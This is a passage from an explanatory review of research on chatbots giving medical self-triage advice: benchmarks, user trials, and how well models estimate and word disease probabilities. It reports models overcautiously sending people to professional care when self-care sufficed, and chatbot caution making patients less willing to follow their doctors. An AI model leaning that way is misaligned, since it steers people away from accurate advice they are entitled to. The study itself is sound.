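Zhou and Li found a similar problem with the 24–48-hour level in ordinary medical messages. Many of the disagreements while they were writing their labelling rules were about the boundary between this level and a routine visit. When two models agreed that a message belonged at the 24–48-hour level, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Researchers rather than clinicians set these labels. The messages also often left out how severe a symptom was or whether it was getting worse, and without those details even a model with perfectly placed cut-offs would have to guess.

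## What happens when real people, with incomplete stories, ask for advice?

A chatbot that lacks an important detail can ask for it instead of guessing, as doctors routinely do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the patient's history was enough for doctors to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. Most tests of language models skip the questioning because researchers write out the relevant facts in advance. People at home often don't know which facts matter.

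### Does the chatbot ask before it advises?

Hua and colleagues designed CARE-Bench to test this. They used GPT-5.5 to rewrite 500 cases from medical dialogues and online consultations, each as one to three patient messages. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the difficult cases. In one case, the patient first describes severe abdominal pain a couple of weeks ago, frequent urination and back pain that hasn't gone away. In the next message, the patient adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint whenever they stand up, which calls for same-day care.

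At each stage, the right reply to the patient's message is one of four actions: asking for more information, advising self-care or monitoring, recommending non-urgent care, or recommending urgent care. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages held back from development. Each model answered once with only the patient's words, and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

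The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100. For each action, it combines how often the model was right when it chose that action with how often it chose the action when it should have. It then averages the four results, so a model can't score well by getting only the commonest action right. The models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 without the instruction and between 46.9 and 63.4 with it. Ten of the 11 improved, but the average results for each action show that the instruction did not help everywhere:

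| What the stage called for | Correct without the instruction | Correct with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Even with the instruction, the models asked first in only a third of the replies that called for it. In 42% of those replies, they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. The instruction seems to have made them more likely to recommend a doctor, which improved the advice for people who needed one but worsened it for people who needed only self-care.

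The models also erred in different directions. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of the stages that called for urgent care, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the stages that called for a question or self-care. Gemini Pro did so in only 14.6%, but it failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the stages that needed it.

ChatGPT-5.5's reply about dizziness included questions, but only after about 160 words of self-care tips, emergency warnings and possible causes. A reader might have eaten something and gone back to bed, or called an ambulance, before reaching them. CARE-Bench gives a mixed reply like this one a single label, based on the main action it communicates. The other two-thirds of replies may therefore have contained questions too, but they did not present answering them as the next step.

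GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and the line between asking and advising was one of the hardest to judge. Two people checked 120 of the labels, and one agreed with 95% while the other agreed with 85%. The test cut replies off at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, so a slightly longer version of the dizziness reply would have lost its questions. But Hua and colleagues estimate that the limit affected at most 4% of replies with the instruction, too few to explain why the models so rarely asked first.

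Mixed replies have some merit because someone who closes the chat after one answer has at least seen the danger signs. Conditional advice of this kind appeared in 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication of the Mount Sinai test. Asking first is better only if the person replies. CARE-Bench can't show whether they would, because the patient's messages are fixed in advance and the next one supplies the missing facts whether or not the model asked for them.

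The models did better when they had all the facts in a case. With the instruction, they were right 73.9% of the time at the final stage, compared with 58.4% across all stages of the same cases. Part of the gain comes from the final stage having a different mix of correct actions. The models were right at every stage in only 34.9% of cases, so a good final answer often followed a premature one that a real person might already have acted on.

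### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had real people ask chatbots about imaginary illnesses. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to picture themselves in one or two of ten situations. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold and hay fever to pneumonia, a pulmonary embolism and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

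Participants read a one-page scenario describing their symptoms, daily life and medical history, with some irrelevant details included deliberately. They then chose one of five levels of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

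The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. GPT-4o was right in 64.7% of its answers, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. People were right less than 44.2% of the time whichever model they used, and the control group did about as well. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

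The gap was much wider for naming conditions. The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition from the doctors' list of red flags.

On their website, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That fits the trial's results for naming conditions, but the trial found no significant difference in choosing a level of care. For someone with chest pain, going to the right place matters more than knowing the name of the illness. The control group also had free access to a good public website written for patients, so the same chatbots might have compared better in a country without one.

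The accuracy of the models' own triage limited how well their users could do. Someone who copied Llama 3's recommendation every time would still have been wrong in about half the cases. Llama 3's users did not do significantly worse than the model alone, but users of the other two models clearly did.

### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer less than half as often as the models had mentioned one. Some of the drop therefore came before the models gave their suggestions, and more of it came afterwards.

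To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One participant given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

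These people presumably didn't know which details mattered. They had a written account of their symptoms in front of them, so they had not forgotten or overlooked any. A person who is really ill has no written account and may be frightened, but can at least check whether it hurts when they press.

People may also put less effort into messages to a machine. Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write imaginary symptom reports, telling some that an AI chatbot would read them and others that a physician would. Those who expected a chatbot wrote reports that were less useful for judging urgency. The reports described unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, according to a university press release on idw, a German science news service. A language model scored the reports on measures that physicians had validated. Nobody tested whether the weaker reports led to worse advice, but the result suggests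 that real messages to chatbots could be less informative than what the same person would tell a doctor.

Some participants in the Oxford trial narrowed the conversation with their questions. "Could this be related to stress?" invites a yes, because almost any symptom could be. The model may then discuss stress at length without mentioning the more dangerous possibilities. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, likewise found that users leave out context and ask leading questions, which can prompt a model to agree with them. This differs from the friend's remark in the Mount Sinai vignettes because here the person seeking reassurance decides what to tell the chatbot.

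The models also made mistakes. Two of them picked out a minor detail, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that instead. In a single conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

The most worrying example involved two people who described the subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room.

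Bean and colleagues present this as an inconsistency, but a sudden onset is a red flag for bleeding around the brain, so the extra word should make a model more worried. The mistake was telling the first person to rest. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which the doctors had listed for this scenario, so that advice was dangerous even without any mention of a sudden onset. A single question about how the headache started would have brought out the missing detail.

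Even good suggestions often made no difference. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the models' suggestions. If a model lists a tension headache, a migraine and a brain haemorrhage, the right condition may be on the list, but the user still has to work out which one it is, which is the hardest part of the decision and one they are poorly equipped to make.

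### Should a chatbot exaggerate to make up for this?

In all four groups of the Oxford trial, participants tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. If people generally play down their symptoms, a chatbot that leans towards caution might correct for it. In the simplest version of this argument, everyone chooses care one level less urgent than they are advised to, so a chatbot that recommended one level too high would lead everyone to the right level of care.

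Most people seem to keep their original decision after reading ChatGPT's advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to choose one of three levels of urgency for a written case, before and after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker. The cases were real patients' own descriptions, written while they were deciding whether to seek care. After reading ChatGPT's answer, 83% of participants kept their original choice, 13% chose more urgent care and 4% chose less urgent care.

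Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 54.8% before ChatGPT's advice and 54.2% after it. But participants recognised more of the emergencies after the advice (90.9%, up from 68.2%), although there were too few emergencies for this to be statistically significant, and they recognised only half as many of the self-care cases (8.1%, down from 16.3%). Participants in this trial were already too cautious about minor complaints, and ChatGPT made them more cautious.

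Ada had the opposite effect. After seeing its advice, participants recognised 36.9% of self-care cases, up from 13.1%, and their overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. They also recognised more emergencies, but again the increase wasn't significant. So advice can make people less alarmed about minor complaints without making them overlook serious ones. Kopka and colleagues chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, so the result doesn't show that symptom checkers in general are better than chatbots. Participants also saw a finished answer instead of having a conversation, so incomplete descriptions of symptoms couldn't affect the advice.

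The paper also reports how often people accepted correct advice, but the figures are inconsistent. It counts 170 Ada users who were wrong at first and then received correct advice, although only about 141 of the 301 were wrong at first.

Whether a study finds the public too relaxed or too anxious depends a good deal on which illnesses it includes, which helps reconcile the two trials. Several of the ten Oxford scenarios were serious, and the trial counted participants as underestimating the urgency if they chose the emergency department for a case labelled as needing an ambulance, although they would still have gone to hospital. Most of the German cases were not emergencies, so people had more room to overreact.

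People mostly seem to consult chatbots about uncertain cases. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients described turning to AI when symptoms were worrying but not clearly serious, often at night or when they were alone. Exaggerating the urgency of every such case would send many of them to hospital unnecessarily. It also wouldn't help someone who has already decided that their chest pain is indigestion and ignores the advice. The Oxford results are a good reason to state real emergencies more forcefully, with the action first and in words that are hard to misread, but not to exaggerate other cases.

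Bean and colleagues also checked whether the chatbots made people more cautious. Participants who used GPT-4o chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference wasn't significant.

Interviews with 24 people in the German study suggest another way alarming answers can backfire. One participant had been fairly sure a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. The participant still thought those could be ruled out, but was now confused and chose more urgent care. Another wanted to see a doctor very quickly because there were so many possible diagnoses. Both wanted a doctor to sort out what the chatbot had told them, though neither had learned anything specific about the danger.

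### Do people do what the chatbot advises?

Most research on this question asks people what they intend to do or remember doing. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review, reports that people say they are less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but found little evidence about what they actually do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice, including on health.

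The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a survey in which 14% of users, or about 14 million people, said that information or advice from AI had led them not to see a healthcare provider they would otherwise have seen. Many of those visits may have been unnecessary, and skipping them would have saved people time and money, but the survey can't show which people needed care.

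*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. Even if the allegations are true, one lawsuit can't show how common such cases are. But pulmonary embolism was also one of the ten Oxford scenarios, and a small average improvement in accuracy could conceal a failure to recognize it.

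The most detailed record of what patients did comes from Ada rather than a general chatbot. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,470 adults who used Ada through the app of Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Participants stated their plans before and after the assessment, and the researchers then checked medical records or asked them what they had done. Immediately after the assessment, 33% changed their plans. Of the 659 people whose later behaviour was known, only 45.4% followed the plan they had stated after the assessment.

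The rest didn't necessarily make a mistake. Among patients who didn't go to an emergency department, a panel of doctors judged 30.0% of the original plans appropriate, 35.3% of the plans after the assessment, and 64.4% of what patients eventually did. Most of the improvement came after people had read the advice and stated their new plan, when the app showed buttons for next steps such as booking a video consultation. Easy access to a family doctor may have improved people's choices more than the advice did, since many who had planned to see a specialist ended up in primary care.

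This observational study had no control group, so some patients might have ended up in the right place without Ada. It enrolled only about 4% of the people invited, and the researchers knew what participants did in about half of cases, mostly because those participants had used the same healthcare network, so people who stayed at home are probably underrepresented. Even so, the results suggest that researchers should not treat a stated intention as an outcome, because a trial that stopped at the second question would have found almost no improvement.

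A chatbot can also affect what happens after the patient reaches a doctor. In a field experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The paper attributes the direction of the changes it observed during visits to defensive safeguards built into AI training. If that is right, a chatbot's caution could influence medical care even when its user has already decided to see a doctor.

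### Would newer models do better?

Newer models have superseded GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the ChatGPT answers in the German trial date from early 2024. Today's models would probably choose the right level of care more often when they have all the facts. Bean and colleagues expect that too, but they think the improvement may not reach users. CARE-Bench partly supports that doubt, because even models as recent as GPT-5.5 rarely asked for missing information before giving advice. The benchmark can't show whether people would now find the advice easier to follow. The control group would also be different today, because AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in 2024.

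The newer studies with real users measured other outcomes. Google invited 5,960 American adults to take part in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). Some used an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two versions that led them through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Participants with the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. This suggests that a chatbot can get a fuller story from people by leading the conversation. But people can feel prepared for an appointment without knowing whether they should make one.

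Google's AMIE, a system designed to take a patient's history, has also talked to real patients before urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that two people turned out to be ineligible because the complaint in their records wasn't what they wanted to discuss, so clinics evidently get incomplete stories too. But these patients had already booked appointments, so the study can't show how well AMIE would advise someone still deciding whether to seek care.

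Developers could also have the model follow fixed questions instead of choosing its own. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. Each flowchart is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation. If an answer is unclear or off topic, the chatbot asks the question again. It handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, but language models had written them all. It was less accurate at choosing the right flowchart from the opening complaint (84.7%), and it could miss an emergency if it chose the wrong one, even if it then followed every step correctly.

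Simulated patients are a weak substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the participants, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for real people. They were also far too consistent, with either all ten or none choosing correctly in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people using the same model. A developer who tested only with simulated patients could have fixed scenarios that real users found easy and released a chatbot that failed on the others.

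## Can models estimate how likely a serious illness is?

A chatbot that weighs a likely cause against a dangerous one needs at least a rough idea of how probable the dangerous one is. Doctors tend to overestimate this probability. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 US primary-care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training. The practitioners read short cases and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research.

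In one case, a 35-year-old smoker has had a cough, fever and worsening breathlessness for five days, and her breath sounds are faint in the lower right lung. Her chance of pneumonia is 25–42%, but the median answer was 80%. In another, a 43-year-old woman has atypical chest pain, a normal ECG and no risk factors. Her chance of cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, is 1–4%, but the median answer was 10%. After a positive exercise stress test, the median answer rose to 70%, although the research supported only 2–11%.

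Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio that each practitioner had implicitly used by comparing the odds before and after each test. The median was 4.8 for a positive chest X-ray, compared with a published figure of 2.6, and 21 for a positive stress test, compared with 2.0–2.7. The practitioners' pneumonia estimates were therefore too high mainly because their estimates before the test were too high. In the chest-pain case, they also gave the test far too much weight. These errors could affect treatment, since 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics for the smoker even after a negative X-ray.

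The survey also included a question that needed no medical knowledge: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, how likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would flag the one who has the disease and about 50 who don't.

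### The same cases in 2023

In October 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same five cases to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 100 times each. These are some of the median answers:

| Case | Range from research | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
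| Pneumonia, after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Pneumonia, after negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before stress test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after positive test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
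| Urinary infection, after positive culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Disease affecting 1 in 1,000, after positive test | 2% | 95% | 2% |

GPT-4 solved the arithmetic question and made better use of negative results than the clinicians did, but like them, it tended to overestimate the probability of pneumonia. Its reasoning was arguably worse than theirs after the positive stress test, when it raised its estimate from 3% to 69%. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, whereas the published ratio would have raised 3% to no more than 8%.

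The good breast-cancer answer may also have been partly luck, because two errors cancelled out. GPT-4's starting figure of 1% was at least three times too high, but it then raised that figure too little after the positive mammogram. A mammogram's published likelihood ratio of 13–33 would have raised it to 12–25%. GPT-4's starting and final figures are close to the 1% and 7% in the textbook screening problem about base rate neglect, so it may have been recalling that problem.

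The patient with the suspected urinary infection had smelly urine but no pain. He had bacteria in his urine without an infection. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4's answer apparently followed the suggestion that he was infected.

Rodman and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians in all five cases, both before testing and after a negative result. This is partly because 100 runs of one model vary less than the answers of 553 people. Before the urine culture, GPT-4's median estimate was further from the truth than the clinicians' median, but its average error was smaller because fewer of its answers were wildly wrong. This consistency is less useful in a chatbot with millions of users, because they would all get the same overestimate.

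### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a number, as Rodman and colleagues did. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, so researchers can also ask "Does this patient have sepsis?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answer is yes.

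Repeated sampling is poorly suited to estimating small risks. Ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%, so they can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 3%. More runs give finer steps, but they measure how much the model's answers vary, not the patient's risk. When asked if a pain is a heart attack, a model might output "no" in every run, whether the true risk is 0.1% or 5%.

The probabilities a model assigns to words are also poor estimates of how likely an illness is. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, on the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. The models had to judge whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, and physicians had established the correct answers from the patients' charts. The word probabilities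 averaged 0.499 for ranking patients by how likely they were to have a condition, and the probabilities the models stated in their answers averaged 0.509, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The word probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, so every patient received nearly the same estimate. That estimate looked acceptable for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, but it was about three times too high for heart failure, which 11% had. The stated numbers were even less accurate for heart failure, off by an average of 59 percentage points for Mistral and 77 for Llama.

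The models' internal activity contained some useful information that their answers didn't reveal. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on that activity, it detected sepsis nearly as well as one trained on the raw records. But the classifier learned from patients whose diagnoses were known, and the language models had no chance to do so. Both language models are also old now, and one is very small.

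Newer models that reason before answering create another difficulty, because their confidence may barely vary between patients. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) asked two open models whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. When gpt-oss-120b answered immediately, its confidence varied from patient to patient. When it reasoned first, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.98% for every patient. In 71.7% of cases its reasoning ended in a verdict, such as "this patient is likely to die", so the next word only repeated it.

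Sampling each answer ten times still produced probabilities that differed from the observed death rates by an average of 24 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 58 for Qwen3-14B. Asking the models to weigh the evidence for both survival and death reduced these errors by only 3 points and 1 point, respectively. Jang and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model to set out the evidence for each outcome and then answer without first announcing a verdict. Its average error across five sets of patients was about 4 points, but the training required data from thousands of patients with known outcomes.

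### Ignoring a base rate and not knowing it

A model can overestimate the chance of a serious illness because it neglects the base rate or because it never learned it. A model that is told a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people and still answers 95% is neglecting the base rate. If the model never learned how common the disease is among the people asking, better reasoning won't supply the missing figure.

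GPT-4 could already solve the textbook version of base rate neglect in 2023, so it is no longer much of a test. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scenarios and asked three models the same questions with and without a detail designed to trigger a bias. In the group of questions that covered base rate neglect, the detail shifted the models' answers by an average of 3 to 8 percentage points, and warnings against the bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The group also covered other biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, so the results don't show how much of the shift came from neglecting base rates. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were also outdated by 2026.

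*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a design that could separate the possible errors. It asks a model for a probability before and after a clue, and for how common the clue is in each group. Bayes' rule then shows whether the second probability follows from the other answers. The test asks which of two hospital colleagues, a man or a woman, is the doctor, but the same method would work for estimating the chance that a headache comes from a brain haemorrhage. It would show whether an alarming estimate came from a wrong initial probability or, as with GPT-4's estimate after the stress test, from giving one finding too much weight.

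*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model whose estimates don't reflect the base rate. MedJev is an open model, small enough to run on a laptop, that outputs probabilities instead of text. One day after patients entered hospital, it estimated how likely they were to die there. It ranked them very well, giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived about 93% of the time. But its average estimated risk of death was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died.

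If the whole error came from assuming the wrong base rate, dividing each patient's odds by about 17 would roughly correct it. An estimate of 50% would become about 6%. Lee and colleagues used a similar correction, a formula with two adjustable numbers that changes the probabilities but keeps the patients in the same order of risk. Fitting it to 50 patients with known outcomes reduced the average error from 29 percentage points to about 3. An error of 3 points is still larger than the death rate, and 50 patients would typically include only one or two deaths. Fitting the formula to more patients reduced the error to 0.7 points.

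MedJev's confidence had looked trustworthy on medical exam questions, where it was within 3 to 6 points of the model's accuracy. But exams are a poor guide to how reliable that confidence is in a hospital, because exam writers spread the correct answers fairly evenly among the options, while in a hospital one of two possible answers may be right 97% of the time.

A hospital can collect 50 or 500 outcomes and use them to correct a model for its own patients. Chatbot companies would find this much harder, because they rarely learn what happened to someone who asked about a headache. Without such follow-up, they also don't know the base rate of serious illness among their users.

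### Common in text or common in people?

A model that lacks a disease's true base rate may rely on how often the disease appears in its training text. Early web searches had a similar fault, because pages about headaches mentioned brain tumours far more often than the frequency of these tumours justified.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how well simple counts could answer 719 exam questions about the most likely diagnosis. For each question, they counted how often each possible diagnosis appeared in the training text of OLMo 7B, a language model, and how often it appeared near the patient's symptoms. They then used Bayes' rule to combine the counts, treating the frequency of the disease's name as its base rate. This method got 46.7% of the questions right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B itself and 20% for guessing.

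The model and the counting method were both right on the same 24.8% of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. The study shows that the statistics of medical writing are enough to reach the model's score, but the model evidently used something else as well.

Evidence from rare diseases points more directly to a bias towards familiar conditions. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that eight small models identified between 7% and 41% of cases of less rare diseases, but only 0.7% to 4.6% of ultra-rare ones. A few famous diseases exaggerate this gap, but when every disease counts equally, accuracy still falls from about 10% to between 1.3% and 4.9%. A separate program that looks up diseases by their features did almost as well on the ultra-rare cases as on the others, so those cases weren't impossible to identify. Rare diseases also tend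 to be mentioned less in text, and the paper couldn't fully separate the effect of rarity from the effect of fewer mentions.

For someone with a common symptom, this bias could lead a model to overestimate the chance of a dangerous disease that people often write about, such as a brain tumour, or to overlook an equally dangerous one that few people have heard of.

### Handing the arithmetic to another program

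A model that can state the right numbers won't necessarily use them. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on this score, a simple checklist for pulmonary embolism. It adds points for findings such as recent surgery, coughing up blood and a fast heartbeat, then sorts patients into low, intermediate and high risk. The model wasn't told the score's name, but when asked how much each finding should count, it gave the exact published points in all 20 attempts.

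The model then rated all 384 combinations of findings. When the description listed only the findings that were present, its ratings matched the score 63% of the time. When the description also listed the absent findings, its ratings matched only 42% of the time, and it rated 24% of the high-risk combinations as low risk. It usually showed no working. When it did and gave a total the researchers could check, the total was right 92% of the time with the short description and 53% with the long one.

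The patients were invented, so a disagreement with the score isn't necessarily a medical error. But in 2% to 3% of comparisons, adding a risk factor lowered the model's rating, which no sensible weighting of the findings can explain. A short program would have calculated the score correctly every time.

MoBayes, a system described in *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), divides the work on this principle. The language model only handles the conversation. It turns a reply such as "I think I had a fever" into a finding and a measure of how sure the patient sounds. A separate program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each disease, then picks the question that should reduce uncertainty most. The language model puts that question into words without access to the probabilities. The program stops when one disease's probability passes a set threshold, or gives no diagnosis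 if it runs out of questions first.

MoBayes makes its base rates explicit, so a clinic can inspect them and replace them with its own without retraining the language model. In tests with simulated patients, Kesmen and colleagues found that MoBayes outperformed leading language models working alone, even when it used much cheaper models. One test gave MoBayes an unfair advantage, because its table of diseases and symptoms came from a million artificial records in the same collection as the test patients. But MoBayes also did better than a language model working alone when that same model had supplied the table. This suggests that language models may contain more usable knowledge than they apply in a conversation.

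The program assumes that symptoms are independent of each other once the disease is known, so it can count closely related symptoms twice. More importantly for triage, it stops asking questions when the probability of the most likely disease reaches a set threshold. A stroke with a 3% chance would never reach that threshold, although 3% may be well above the threshold for going to hospital. A version for worried people at home would have to track each dangerous disease separately and keep asking until its probability was low enough to ignore or high enough to act on.

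### Estimates checked against what happened

Few studies compare a language model's probabilities with what later happened to patients. The emergency probabilities that Yamin and colleagues collected, for example, could be scored only against clinicians' labels. *CURA* (2026) notes that most research on predicting risk with clinical language models measures how well the models rank patients, with little attention to calibration. In an early comparison, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, GPT models ranked patients in two hospital datasets less well than conventional machine learning trained on local records.

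Jang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, a newer model, to state probabilities for intensive-care patients. Its estimates of the risk of death were off by an average of 8.5 percentage points, in a group where 14% died. Its estimates of the risk of sepsis in the next six hours were off by an average of 16 points, although only 4% of the patients developed it. The model could not have underestimated a 4% risk by more than 4 points on average, so most of that error must have been overestimation.

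Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with doctors in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. They gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the records of 201 patients at a Turkish hospital who had survived the first days after bleeding around the brain. They asked it to estimate the chance of a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain, which 30% of the patients developed. The model ranked the patients by risk about as well as two experienced intensive-care specialists, scoring 0.70 to 0.75 against their 0.71 to 0.76. A simple measure of brain swelling on the first scan scored 0.72.

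The model's probabilities were also reasonably accurate. Those based on the first day's data were close to the observed rates, but by the fifth day they were somewhat too high, and a stated 40% corresponded to a risk of about 32%. Repeated runs differed by about 4 points on average. As in the psychiatric triage study, the model's confidence ratings poorly predicted whether it was right.

Depending on the day, the model gave a "low" rating to 3% to 12% of the patients who developed the complication, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. It also gave a "low" rating to fewer of the patients who stayed well, 31% compared with about 53% for the specialists. Ay and colleagues attribute the difference to a more cautious cut-off rather than better judgement. Chatbots showed the same pattern in triage.

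These results are encouraging for estimating a risk of 30% in patients with scans and blood tests, but they are much weaker evidence about estimates for a person at home, whose risk may be below 1%. An error of 4 percentage points would rarely change a doctor's decision if it raised an estimate from 30% to 34%, but raising one from 0.5% to 4.5% is enough to send someone to hospital who should have stayed at home. No researchers appear to have asked a chatbot for the probability of serious illness in people who consulted it from home and then followed those people to find out who was ill.

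## Do models' probability words match the numbers?

A chatbot can estimate a risk correctly and still mislead people when it puts the estimate into words. Chatbots mostly use verbal probabilities, such as "possible" or "unlikely", instead of numbers. Readers have to guess roughly what number the word stands for, and their guess may be very different from the chatbot's estimate.

### How people read the words

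*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others gave numbers for 52 probability expressions. The average for most expressions varied only modestly between groups. The averages also followed a simple rule, in which adding "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 72%, which is 28 points short of certainty, "very likely" should mean about 86%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a later review of 33 health studies, found averages of 72% for "likely" and 84% for "very likely", close to what the rule predicts.

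The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. Some put it near zero, perhaps because anything that isn't impossible is possible, and others put it near 50%. The average in the health studies was 43%, though few participants may have understood the word that way.

Individual answers varied widely, even for words whose averages seemed reasonable. Answers for "rare" ranged from 0% to 80%, and for "common" from 10% to 100%. As Andreadis and colleagues point out, we can't be sure that a patient will think a "common" problem is more likely than a "rare" one.

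For serious illness, a bigger problem is that no everyday word seems to convey a risk below 1%, and many people who ask a chatbot about a headache probably have a risk that low. People read "unlikely" as 18% on average and "rare" as 10%. In one general-practice study, even "almost never" came out at 9.9%. Some of this may be an artefact, since people asked for a percentage tend to offer round numbers and seldom think of 0.3%.

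### When the news is worse

People also tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is more serious, which researchers call the severity effect. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same statement about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so base rates gave no reason to read the word differently. Participants rated how well each value from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-matching value averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

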